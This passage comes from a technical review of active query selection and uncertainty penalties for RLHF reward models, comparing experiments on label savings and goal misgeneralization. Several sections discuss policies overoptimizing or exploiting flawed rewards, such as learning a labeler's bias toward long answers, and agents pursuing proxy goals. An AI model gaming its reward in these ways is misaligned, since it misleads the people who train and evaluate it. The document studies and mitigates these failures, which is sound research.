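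In linear regression, the weights brought the fitted model close to the one that training on the fully labeled pool would have produced, but in neural networks they usually made the result slightly worse. The main test used a network with about 80,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits. The weights removed the bias and reduced the noise in the estimated loss, yet the network trained with them had a higher test loss and lower accuracy than one trained without them.

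Farquhar and colleagues explain this by a second bias in the opposite direction. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss underestimates its loss on new data. Selecting harder examples than usual raises the training loss, which partly cancels this error, so removing only one bias leaves the other. The researchers compare the effect of the skewed selection to regularization, which deliberately keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.

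These experiments did not involve preference comparisons or language models, so we can only guess which result applies to reward models. The correction has a better chance of helping when only a linear head is trained on frozen embeddings, which is more like linear regression, than when every layer is trained, which is more like the neural network.

Weights that restore the pool's proportions can also undo the effect of targeting. In the example from Das and colleagues, one prompt in 10,000 reveals a feature that the others don't. If the selection rule was almost certain to pick that prompt early in a run of 100 labels, the prompt's label would get about a hundredth of the normal weight. Farquhar and colleagues say the correction matters less when the training data does not represent the test data, because the shift between the two will usually outweigh the bias from selection. A team that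 wants its reward model to be right on rare inputs has reason to leave those labels at full weight.

### Which labels to train on

A sensible default is to mix in some randomly chosen comparisons, which keeps the training data partly representative and includes some pairs on which the ensemble agrees. The table shows that this reduces the skew but does not remove it. Even with equal numbers of random and selected comparisons, the weight on lists is 0 instead of −0.57.

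The team should also draw a random validation set from the responses it cares about and never train on it, because accuracy on the selected pairs, which the rule picked for being hard, will look too low. With 300 random comparisons and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy will usually be within about 4.5 points of the truth. The team can then train with and without the weights and keep whichever reward model does better on the validation set. It can also test both models on the unfamiliar comparisons held out to check the uncertainty estimator, since a weighting that helps on ordinary questions may hurt on rare ones.

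The weights can be tried later only if someone recorded each q during selection. Farquhar and colleagues found that, of 15 highly cited papers on active learning with neural networks, two mentioned the bias from active selection and none corrected it. They also cite earlier work showing that actively collected datasets often stay in use longer than the algorithms that selected them, so a later team may inherit a skew that it can't measure.

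Another choice is whether to keep labels from earlier rounds. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds, each time collecting comparisons from the latest policy, retraining the reward model from the same starting point and training the policy again. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels. They compared training on only the newest labels, on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, and on everything collected so far. Training on everything worked much better, though it takes more computation each round.

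In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, most methods improved little after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was safer than continuing from the previous round's policy, which often failed to recover from early overoptimization. Wolf and colleagues did not select comparisons by uncertainty, so their results apply most directly to retraining. But the results suggest that old random labels are worth keeping when adding new targeted ones.

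### Keeping the ensemble's guesses out of its own training data

An ensemble can label the pairs it is confident about without human input. AERO uses these labels to train the policy but not the ensemble. Singhal and colleagues reason that training the ensemble on its own guesses would gradually corrupt its estimate of what people want.

Suppose four ensemble members predict probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 that people prefer the first response in a pair. If the ensemble's own prediction becomes the training label, training raises all four probabilities, and the lowest rises most. The members end up closer together and more confident, but the label has added no information about people's preferences.

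The effect is especially clear with a Bayesian linear head whose uncertainty estimate doesn't depend on the answers. Training on ten of the model's own predicted answers would reduce its uncertainty exactly as much as training on ten human answers. The acquisition rule would then stop choosing those pairs, so a wrong prediction would also prevent the query that could correct it.

AERO's ablations, which remove or change one part of the method at a time, don't test this choice. One of them compares ways for the ensemble to guess labels. Averaging all the members led to slightly better and steadier policies than using one randomly drawn member.

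### Lowering the reward where the ensemble disagrees

The alternative to asking is to train the policy on a more cautious reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores of an ensemble:

- the mean, which averages the members' scores
- the worst case, which takes the lowest score
- the variance penalty, which takes the mean minus λ times the variance

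Suppose five reward models score two answers. They give the first one 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.9, and the second one 4, 4, 4, 4 and −1.

| Rule | Steady answer | Disputed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Worst case | 1.90 | −1.00 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | 2.00 | 2.60 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The disputed answer ranks first under the mean score or a light variance penalty, while the answer with steadier scores ranks first under the worst-case score or a heavier penalty. The right choice depends on whether the fifth member's low score reflects a real fault in the disputed answer.

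Coste and colleagues tested the rules on a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and simulated labels. In some runs, they deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong. With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved final quality by about 30% without label noise and 75% with it. The mean still led to overoptimization on the noisy labels, but the two cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the initial policy. Without the cautious rules, the penalty had to be 20 times larger to have the same effect, and it reduced quality.

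### Where the variance penalty comes from

The size of λ was a matter of trial and error until Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three rules from one formula. They treat the reward of a response as a distribution, such as the five scores with equal weight. An imaginary adversary may shift the weight toward low scores, but pays β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the shifted distribution and the original one. The cautious reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach, which works out to

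−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

The adversary multiplies the weight on each score r by exp(−r/β), then rescales the weights to sum to 1. For the disputed answer with β = 1, this raises the weight on the fifth member from 20% to 97% and lowers the weighted average score to −0.87. Adding the adversary's penalty of 1.45 for changing the weights gives a cautious reward of 0.58.

Expanding the logarithm gives

mean − variance/(2β) + smaller terms for skew and other departures from a bell curve

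If the scores are normally distributed, the extra terms are zero and the variance penalty is exact, with λ = 1/(2β). A very large β penalizes the adversary's shifts so heavily that only the mean remains. As β approaches zero, the formula approaches the worst case.

Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the coefficient that already limits how far the policy moves from its initial version, so a team would have nothing extra to tune. The disputed answer shows where the shortcut breaks down:

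| β | Full formula | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.52 | 2.60 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −5.00 |

The derivation explains the form of the penalty better than its size. At β = 0.25, the shortcut gives a reward far below the lowest score from any member, which no weighting of the five scores could justify. One of the reinforcement-learning runs in Coste's study used β = 0.01, for which the derivation prescribes λ = 50. The study used 0.1 for its variance penalty in similar runs. Hahami and colleagues allow the two coefficients to differ, and suggest that a freely chosen λ may compensate for poorly calibrated spread.

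Small ensembles also make the penalty on each response noisy. With five members, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71% of its true value. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the shortcut as a default because the higher terms are even harder to estimate. Their main text presents the mathematics but no experiments.

### How well the penalties hold up

These penalties all rely on uncertainty being high where the reward model is wrong. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) states that, in best-of-n selection, subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty works if the uncertainty is small for typical responses and large for atypical ones. The penalties don't catch errors that all ensemble members share. If all five members overrate an answer at 4, the mean and the minimum are both 4 and the variance penalty is zero.

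Xu and colleagues also warn that raw scores can vary widely among ensemble members that predict the same choices. If one member scores every answer to a prompt five points lower than the others do, the worst-case score will nearly always come from that member, and the policy will train against a single reward model. Developers can avoid this by centering each member's scores within a prompt before combining them.

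Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports the largest recent gain, a reduction of up to 93.6% in cases of agents exploiting a flawed reward, compared with nine other algorithms. The method shrinks the reward when an ensemble of value estimates disagrees or when annotators give inconsistent ratings. However, the tests used small grid worlds and simulated robots with synthetic annotators, and the method assumes that the reward's errors are limited by the measured uncertainty. The results don't show how the method would work for a language model whose reward models are confidently wrong.

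Distance-based penalties need no ensemble. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* derives its distance penalty as a form of the same caution. The penalty lowers the reward for responses whose features are far from those of the initial policy's responses. Like any distance-based rule, it can also penalize good answers of a new kind.

*Pessimism's Paradox* tested a different kind of caution, which keeps the policy close to its starting point during an initial round of training on recorded preferences. The researchers then trained each policy against the average score of three reward models and tracked how far that score exceeded accuracy on math problems. The total gap was 31.1 for the least cautious policy, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most cautious. This suggests that a cautious start may not make later training safe, but the evidence is weak. It comes from three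 settings with one pair of models, and the measurements showed little of the proposed cause, a loss of variety in the policy's answers. The proof in the appendix also implies that more caution should increase variety.

### Asking and penalizing

A penalty changes the policy's behavior but not the reward model. If four of the five members are right about the disputed answer, the policy loses a good answer, and further training against the same ensemble won't restore it. A person's judgment could settle the question. If people like the answer and retraining brings all five scores to about 3, the cautious reward rises from 0.58 to about 3 and the penalty disappears without any adjustment. If people dislike it, all five scores fall and the policy correctly avoids the answer.

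Penalties are still useful because they cover every response the policy produces, while a label covers one pair and whatever the reward model learns from it. They also make sense for a response that would be dangerous to try before anyone has judged it. Lowering the reward for a response just because people's tastes differ is more debatable.

The two approaches interfere when a team uses both, because a penalized policy stops producing the responses that people most need to judge. Coste and colleagues found that, on noisy labels, the variance among reward models grew about 2.5 times while the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% with a variance penalty. This is the penalty's intended effect, but it also means that candidates sampled from the penalized policy would show little disagreement, so an acquisition rule would have little to choose from.

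Suppose that, in the worked example, the policy trained on the mean reward writes the disputed answer once in 100 attempts, so about 15% of sets of sixteen samples include it. The best policy under a movement penalty with β = 1 gives each response a probability proportional to its initial probability times exp(reward). Lowering the reward from 3 to 0.58 makes the answer about 11 times rarer, so it would appear in about 1.4% of sets. With fewer chances to label the answer, the disagreement lasts longer, and so does the penalty for disagreement.

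Collecting good queries calls for a bonus for uncertainty instead of a penalty. Hahami and colleagues show that averaging over the uncertainty, without assuming an adversary, turns the minus sign into a plus and gives mean + variance/(2β) for a bell curve. With the full formula and β = 1, the disputed answer would score 3.78. A policy trained on that reward would write more disputed answers, much as the exploration bonus in DEPO favors rarely compared responses. This is useful if the policy only supplies candidates to annotators, but risky if it talks to users.

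A team could therefore train two policies, an exploratory one to generate comparisons and a conservative one to release, but this requires a second training run. Sampling candidates before applying the penalty would take less compute. Whenever the mean reward and the penalized reward rank different responses first in the same set of samples, the team could send those two responses to a person. In the example, the pair would be the steady answer and the disputed one, and the person's choice would directly inform what the policy should do. The policy must still produce the disputed answer at least occasionally, so the team would have to apply the penalty lightly during collection.

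Coste and colleagues never retrained their reward models during policy training, and they left open whether ensembles would help as much if people kept supplying new labels. A test of ensembles combined with new labels would have to track, over several rounds, both the quality of the released policy and the number of reward-model errors that the labels uncover, because a penalty could improve the policy while reducing the number of errors found.

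## Checking how many labels the selection saves

Researchers measure how many labels targeted queries save by finding how many labels on randomly chosen queries it takes to match a model trained on the targeted ones. If random selection needs 30,000 labels and targeted selection needs 10,000, targeting reduces the labels needed by a factor of three.

A small gain in accuracy can produce a large saving in labels, because each extra label helps less than the one before. Suppose a reward model gains one point of accuracy every time the number of random labels doubles. A selection rule that is one point better at every budget then needs half as many labels to reach the same accuracy, and a rule that is three points better needs an eighth as many. If accuracy also varies by a point from one training run to the next, chance alone can produce an apparent twofold saving.

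### What to hold fixed

Targeted selection and the random baseline should get the same number of labels, counting any used to warm up the ensemble or tune the selection rule. Both should choose from the same candidates. If the targeted method chooses among fresh responses from the current policy and the baseline uses an old dataset, the fresh responses may explain a difference in results. Everything else should match, such as how often the team updates the policy.

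The team should repeat each run with several random seeds. It should also include computing costs in the comparison, since generating a hundred candidates per label is an expense the baseline doesn't have. The judge that scores the results should not also supply the labels, because a policy can learn a labeler's mistakes along with its preferences. Each of the preference experiments below falls short on at least one of these points.

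### Early tests on robots, games and summaries

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested the effect of selection alone. Their algorithm drew about ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and kept those on which the predictions of three reward models varied most. The control differed only in picking pairs at random. They averaged five runs with 700 labels each on simulated robotics tasks, and three runs with 5,500 labels each on Atari games. A program supplied the labels by checking which clip earned more true reward.

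Gleave and Irving later summarized the results by saying that selection improved label efficiency in about three-quarters of the tasks. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that selection hurt in some tasks. They called variance a crude approximation and said a team should ideally choose queries by the expected value of the answer.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also reports that an Atari run cost about $25 in rented computing, and that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Halving the labels would have saved $18 per run, so a selection method that did this would have saved money only if its extra computing cost less than $18.

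Gleave and Irving hid the human labels on 92,858 comparisons of Reddit summaries and let each selection rule reveal 4,096 of them. For each label, the rule picked one of 16 random comparisons. The rules were least-confident selection, ensemble variance, and a form of Thompson sampling that drew one reward model and picked the comparison it scored highest. Over five seeds, none of them significantly beat random selection after 1,024 or 4,096 labels, either on held-out Reddit summaries or on the shifted set of news summaries.

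This test left little room for improvement. Even with the full dataset, a reward model of the same size agreed with people only 61.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Selection could therefore add at most about 12 points over guessing, and random selection already achieved some of that gain. Gleave and Irving suggested estimating the best achievable accuracy by greedily adding whichever labels most improve held-out accuracy, but left this to future work.

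### Choosing among a hundred fresh responses

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, a 2024 paper from a Google DeepMind team, reported a much larger saving. For each prompt, the language model Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, and a selection rule chose two of them. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro simulated the labeler, computing a Bradley–Terry probability for each pair and sampling its answer from that probability.

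After training, the agent's own reward model picked the best of 100 new responses to each test prompt. The team measured how often the simulated labeler would prefer that pick to an ordinary Gemini Nano response. The policy itself never changed. The team compared four rules:

- random selection, which takes two responses at random
- Boltzmann exploration, which favors responses that a single reward model scores highly
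- infomax, which takes the pair whose predicted preference varies most across ten reward heads
- double Thompson sampling, which draws two heads and takes the favorite response of each

Averaged over five seeds, double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about 3,000 labels to match the quality that random selection reached with 30,000. Boltzmann exploration, the best method without uncertainty estimates, fell well short of double Thompson sampling, so the uncertainty estimates account for part of the gain.

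Infomax did very well at first and then fell far behind double Thompson sampling. The team suggested that Infomax selects queries for the information they give, whether or not that information helps to find good responses. For example, it may use labels to learn exactly how bad a poor response is, which doesn't help a reward model that only has to pick the best of 100 responses.

The team noticed that the saving seemed to grow with the number of labels. They speculated that it might reach several orders of magnitude with billions of interactions, but acknowledged that the plots were not conclusive. Every method's quality also appeared to level off, which they attributed to the reward model's limited capacity.

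### Separating online updates from the choice of pairs

Asghari and colleagues report that their algorithm matched conventional training on 200,000 simulated choices with fewer than 20,000. This is a combined figure for several changes, which they introduced in four versions of the algorithm:

| Version | Where the responses come from | How it chooses the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | the initial policy | at random |
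| Periodic | the latest policy, retrained after every 25,600 choices | at random |
| Online | the current policy, updated after every 64 choices | two at random from sixteen responses |
| Information-directed | the current policy, updated after every 64 choices | the highest-variance pair among sixteen responses |

The tenfold saving compares the information-directed version with the offline one, so it includes the effects of moving from offline to online training, none of which involve choosing better comparisons for the labeler. The online version uses newer responses. It also trains its policy on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of its sixteen responses, while the offline version trains on random pairs. Finally, it adds a small positive constant to the training signal, which stops the policy from collapsing partway through.

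The online version is the fair control for selection because it draws random pairs from the same sixteen responses. The information-directed version did better, so choosing pairs by variance helped. Asghari and colleagues show the online version's win rate only as a curve, and they don't report how many labels variance selection saved or describe repeated runs with different seeds. They say that earlier work on active exploration reported two- to fivefold savings on a narrower range of prompts.

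#### The 1,000-fold figure

Asghari and colleagues also project that their algorithm would match offline training on a billion labels after seeing one million. This is an extrapolation. The training set had 200,000 prompts with one choice each, so the projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels. It assumes that the win rate w after n labels follows

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

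with a and b fitted separately for each method. Under this formula, the saving grows as n^(k − 1), where k is the information-directed version's b divided by the offline version's. To grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at one million, k has to be about 2.2. With the same starting point, a k of 1.8 would give a saving of about 230-fold at one million labels, and a k of 1.5 would give about 70-fold.

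The formula also assumes that the win rate keeps rising toward 100%. If it levels off, as the curves in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* appeared to, the projection fails.

### Letting the ensemble answer some of the queries

Another way to save labels is to skip the prompts on which the reward models already agree. In AERO, by Singhal and colleagues, the policy writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each of 20 reward heads votes for the response it rates highest. A prompt scores higher when the votes are more spread out. AERO then finds the cutoff that best splits the batch into low-scoring and high-scoring prompts. The high-scoring prompts go to the labeler, and the ensemble labels the rest.

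AERO's closest competitor is SEA, from *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024). SEA picks the first response by Thompson sampling and the second by how much the ensemble's predictions vary when comparing it with the first. AERO chooses its labeled pairs in nearly the same way, so the two methods differ mainly in which prompts get an outside label.

Singhal and colleagues compared the two on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against a fixed set of its own, with a correction for length:

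| Policy | AERO | SEA | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 44.39 with 18,300 labels | 44.36 with 27,300 labels | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 15.32 ± 0.38 with 31,500 | 14.23 ± 0.21 with 45,300 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 11.71 ± 0.43 with 27,300 | 11.54 ± 0.50 with 45,300 | 3 |

The 8-billion-parameter result is a third fewer labels for the same score, but it comes from one run of each method. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so chance alone would move a win rate near 44% by roughly 1.7 points. AERO's score in that run rose only from 40.60 to 40.89 between 6,600 and 12,500 labels, then gained 3.5 points by 18,300. The researchers describe the run as a scaling check, and they don't claim a clear winner on the smallest model.

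The difficult prompts in Arena-Hard also showed no clear difference between the 8-billion-parameter policies. After correction for style, AERO scored 17.2, SEA scored 15.8 and the policy before this training scored 17.0, with overlapping confidence intervals.

#### The random-routing control

AERO could use fewer labels simply because it sends fewer prompts to the labeler. To test this, Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts at random and kept everything else the same, using the 1-billion-parameter model and three seeds. AERO had the higher average win rate at every label budget that both methods reached, and it did better overall in all three pairs of runs. If the choice of prompts made no difference, AERO would still do better in all three pairs one time in eight.

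A second control sent the 46% of prompts with the most disagreement for labeling, without the adaptive cutoff. Its final win rate was nearly the same as AERO's, so ranking prompts by disagreement matters more than how AERO sets the cutoff.

Extra runs varied the share of prompts sent to the labeler. With 15%, the run used 10,400 labels and ended with a win rate of 66.2% against the initial policy. With 65%, it used 39,800 labels and ended at 66.8%. AERO's own runs used about 27,000 labels and ended between 63.8% and 64.6%. The extra runs had only one seed each, but they suggest that the number of labels hardly affects the result in this setup. If so, matching a rival with a third fewer labels is weak evidence of choosing better ones, and the random-routing control is more informative than that comparison.

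#### Counting the computing

Singhal and colleagues report how much extra computing it took to save labels, which is unusual. Across three runs of the smallest model, AERO used 81,800 labels and about 160 GPU-hours. Online DPO, which labels one pair of fresh responses for every prompt, used 192,000 labels and about 67 GPU-hours. AERO saved about 110,000 labels but used about 93 more GPU-hours.

If a GPU-hour costs $2 and people paid $15 an hour take a minute per comparison, the extra computing would cost about $190, while the labels saved would have cost about $27,500. With human labels, the saving would be well worth the extra computing, unlike in the Atari example. It would matter much less when a program provides the labels, as in this experiment.

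### The best rule for the reward model and the best rule for the policy

*ActiveUltraFeedback* compares selection rules on two tasks, training a policy with DPO and training a separate reward model. Thirty open language models from 12 families each wrote a response to every prompt, and each rule picked two of the responses. A large language model then scored both, and the higher-scoring response counted as preferred.

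Two of the rules are meant to select pairs with a large gap in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws two reward functions and takes the best response under one and the worst under the other. DeltaUCB takes the pair in which one response could plausibly beat the other by the widest margin.

Suppose the ensemble scores three responses at 2.0 ± 0.5, 1.9 ± 0.5 and −1.0 ± 0.3. The probability that the first beats the second could be from 29% to 75%, so infomax picks that pair. The probability that the first beats the third is between 90% and 98%, so DeltaUCB picks the first and third, a pair that a rule based on disagreement would give low priority.

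The table shows how much each rule improved on the base model. The base model's average score was 0.506 on the four policy benchmarks and 0.290 on RewardBench 2, which tests the reward model. The researchers count a difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 for the policy or 0.02 for the reward model.

| Rule | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
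| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | +0.137 | +0.100 |

DeltaQwen needs no labels. It pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes the larger model's response is better. It produced the best policy but the worst reward model. DeltaUCB produced the best reward model and a policy close to the best. Infomax produced a significantly worse policy than random selection, and its advantage over random selection for the reward model fell just short of significance.

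The researchers' explanation is that DPO gets a cleaner signal from two answers that clearly differ in quality than from two strong answers that are nearly equal. DeltaQwen also did much worse with two other algorithms that train a policy on comparisons, while DRTS and DeltaUCB stayed near the top.

The number of labels saved also depended on the task. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB beat policies trained on 60,000 random pairs, which is the basis for the claim that active selection needs one-sixth of the data. The reward model needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection, a saving of only a third. These figures cover annotations but not the compute used to generate 30 responses to every prompt.

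### Standard rules on problems with checkable answers

Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn More with Less*, found that standard uncertainty rules for choosing training problems also failed to beat random selection in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. There, a program checks whether an answer is right, so there are no human comparisons and no reward model.

Yi and colleagues blame a mismatch between how unsure the model is of its answers and how often those answers are wrong. This resembles the weak link between ensemble spread and error that Gleave and Irving measured. In the offline version of the alternative from Yi and colleagues, the model answers each problem several times, and the rule favors problems where the model is less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones. Training on the 30% of the data selected this way matched training on all of it.

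The method in *Learn More with Less* chooses problems based on which sampled answers are right, so a team would need an answer key for every candidate problem. The method therefore reduces training more clearly than it reduces annotation. It also skips problems on which the model is confident when wrong and unsure when right, though a team might want to correct those errors.

### Why the results differ

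The preference experiments differ in almost every part of the setup:

| Study | Source of the labels | Candidate pairs per label | Source of the final score | Did uncertainty beat random selection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | the task's true reward | about 10 | the same true reward | on most tasks |
| Gleave and Irving | people | 16 | people | no |
| *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* | a reward model | 4,950 | the same reward model | yes, especially with double Thompson sampling |
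| Asghari and colleagues | a reward model | 120 | the same reward model | yes, by an unstated number of labels |
| Singhal and colleagues | a reward model | 190 | the same reward model and GPT-4 Turbo | yes, for choosing prompts |
| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | a language model | 435 | separate benchmarks | not for the policy, unclear for the reward model |

#### Similar ensemble members

Similarity among the ensemble members, which Gleave and Irving suspected, can't completely explain their failure, because the ten heads in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* also shared one frozen language model. A training penalty kept each of those heads near its own random starting weights, which may have preserved enough variety. Repetitive queries, which Melo and colleagues avoided on the same kind of summaries, probably also contributed to Gleave and Irving's failure.

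#### Fixed pools and fresh responses

Gleave and Irving could choose only from pairs that someone had already collected, and they warned that this might understate the value of selection. The later experiments sampled new responses and had many more pairs to choose from.

Among these language-model experiments, the one with human labels used a fixed pool, and those with fresh responses used simulated labels. Nobody has judged a fresh response yet, and a simulated labeler can do it immediately. As a result, we can't tell how much of the later success comes from better candidates and how much from easier labelers.

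#### Different goals

The final measurement also affects which rule looks best. Double Thompson sampling performed best in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, where the reward model was used to pick the best of 100 responses. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, it produced a worse policy and a worse reward model than random selection did. The rule tends to compare two strong responses, which helps to identify the best one but gives the reward model few examples of bad ones.

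Infomax has a mixed record too. It fell behind when the responses came from a fixed policy, but Asghari and colleagues used practically the same rule successfully with a policy that kept improving. They didn't compare it with double Thompson sampling, though. The rule may have worked there because fewer of the sixteen responses were poor, so it wasted fewer labels on them.

#### Simulated labelers

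AERO's labeler has no noise. The labeler in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* gives the same answer twice only 62% of the time on average, but its noise exactly follows the Bradley–Terry formula that the reward model assumes. Human labelers can also misunderstand a question or miss a feature.

Christiano and colleagues tested both human and simulated labels, though not in their comparison with random selection. On robotics tasks, a human label was between half as useful and just as useful as a simulated one. On most Atari games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often only as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. They suggested that this was because contractors made errors, disagreed with each other, and worked at uneven speeds, which concentrated the labels in a few parts of the game. Uneven speeds could hurt targeted selection more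 than random selection, because targeted queries go out of date as the reward model changes.

#### One model as both labeler and judge

In three of the experiments, the same reward model supplied both the labels and the main score. If this simulated labeler overrates long answers, a good selection rule will reveal that preference sooner than random selection would, the policy will write longer answers, and the labeler will give it a higher score. This looks like a label saving, although people may like the new policy less. The labeler in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* agreed with held-out human choices about helpfulness 75.5% of the time, so it could have made errors of this kind.

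A second judge makes this less likely, so AERO's AlpacaEval 2 scores are better evidence than its win rates. A small human test would be better still. A team could train one policy on targeted labels and another on the same number of randomly chosen labels, then ask people to compare their answers to 400 new prompts. A 55% preference for the targeted policy would be about two standard errors from an even split.

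## Separating label savings from better generalization

When targeted labels beat the same number of random ones, more random labels might eventually have closed the gap, or might never have. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, reported a result that fits both readings. They trained image classifiers on bird photographs in which 95% of the birds appeared over their usual background, land or water. In the test photographs, the background was unrelated to the type of bird. Labeling the images the classifier was least confident about gave accuracy 11 points higher than labeling the same number at random, and it reached random selection's final accuracy with a fifth as many labels.

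The 11-point gain, which looks like better generalization, and the fivefold label saving, which looks like efficiency, come from the same pair of curves. The experiment ended too early to tell whether random selection would have closed the 11-point gap with more labels.

### Two views of the same gain

One view is that targeting queries saves labels but doesn't produce a better reward model in the end. A selection rule and random labeling draw from the same pool of candidate comparisons, so random labeling will eventually turn up every kind of pair the rule would have picked. With enough labels, a reward model that can represent people's preferences should learn them either way. Recent work often describes its goal as saving labels. Zhao and Jun want to minimize the number of queries while maintaining the reward model's quality, and Singhal and colleagues measure efficiency by the total number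 of queries used during training.

The other view is that targeting changes which reward function the model learns. Many functions fit a typical preference dataset about equally well. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models that did so but diverged on new responses. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this ambiguity does not depend on dataset size. More comparisons of the usual kind do not rule out any of these functions, but a few comparisons on which the functions differ could rule out most of them.

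Each view is right about some pools of candidates. What matters is how often the informative pairs turn up.

### If 2% of pairs separate length from quality

Suppose the longer answer is better in 98% of the pairs in a pool, and the shorter answer is better in the other 2%. Only the 2% can show whether people care about length or quality. A random sample of 1,000 labels contains about 20 of these pairs. If a selection rule picks them 20% of the time, its 1,000 labels contain about 200. Random sampling would need about 10,000 labels to include that many, so targeting saves about nine labels out of ten.

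Suppose a reward model has only two weights, with true values of 0 for length and 2 for quality, and the two answers in each pair differ by one unit in each. People then choose the better answer 88% of the time. By the Fisher information formula, the estimated length weight has a standard error of about 0.35 with 1,000 random labels, 0.12 with 1,000 selected labels and 0.11 with 10,000 random labels. Ten times as many random labels therefore give about the same precision as the selected ones, as the label-savings view predicts.

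To find 200 separating pairs in a pool where they make up 2%, the selection rule has to score at least 10,000 candidates, as many as random labeling would have to label. It saves labels because a computer scores the candidates and people label only the ones it selects.

| Share of separating pairs in the pool | In 1,000 random labels | In 1,000 selected labels | Random labels needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
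| 2% | 20 | 200 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 200 | 200,000 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

The middle row assumes that the rule still picks separating pairs 20% of the time, which is generous when they are so rare. At five minutes per comparison, 200,000 labels would take one person about eight years of full-time work. Random labeling would catch up in principle, but a team is unlikely to collect that many labels.

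If two features always rise and fall together in the pool, comparisons can't separate their effects, as Liu and colleagues show. Labeling more random pairs from that pool doesn't help, and neither does selecting pairs from it, just as questions about one training environment can't reveal the weight of a feature it lacks. Someone has to produce new candidates, for example by asking a language model to write a short correct answer and a padded wrong one.

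### Whether the number or the share matters

The calculation above assumes that training makes full use of every label, but neural networks often learn a rule that is only nearly right. The 10,000 random labels and the 1,000 selected ones each contain 200 separating pairs, which make up 2% of the random set and 20% of the selected set. If people always choose the better answer, a reward model that scores only length predicts 98% of the choices in the random set and 80% in the selected set. Its accuracy on random labels stays at 98% however many are added, so if training tends to stop at a rule that accurate, more random labels won't correct it.

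Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that a reinforcement learning policy can count as a solution even if it always follows a proxy, a goal that usually leads to the same behavior as the intended one. This can happen when the share of training situations that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the shortfall in reward that training tolerates.

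One set of experiments used a simulated mouse in small mazes. In one environment, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. After training on randomly drawn mazes, the mouse went to the corner and ignored the cheese unless it had been elsewhere in about 10% of the training mazes. The threshold was also about 10% in a second environment and about 1% in a third. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun levels greatly improved the agent's behavior, so the required share varies by task.

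Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried longer training in the environment with the 1% threshold. When 0.1% of the mazes were distinguishing, training on random mazes gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of random training did worse than 200 million steps of most of the selective methods, which replayed the mazes where the mouse's score seemed furthest below the best possible score.

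The reward was always correct in these experiments, and extra training took only computing time. The experiments are an analogy for reward models trained on human labels, and nobody has shown that the same thresholds apply to those models.

### Three conditions for better generalization

Suppose a team collects n targeted labels. Let h be the share of them that are separating pairs, and a the probability that a person picks the better answer on such a pair. The expected surplus of right answers over wrong ones is

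n × h × (2a − 1)

With 1,000 labels, h at 20% and a at 88%, the surplus is 152. With random labels, h is 2% and the surplus is 15. The surplus is zero if h is zero, which can happen because the pool has no separating pairs or because the rule doesn't pick them. It is also zero if people do no better than chance. Targeting can therefore improve generalization only if:

1. someone can produce separating inputs
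2. the signal flags them more often than random selection would
3. people answer them correctly

#### Producing the inputs

Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that selecting mazes could not help when every available maze had the cheese in the corner. Their main editing method could move walls but not the cheese, so it couldn't create mazes that distinguished reaching the cheese from reaching the corner either. A version that could move the cheese filled its training set with such mazes and avoided the wrong goal, even when their initial share was zero.

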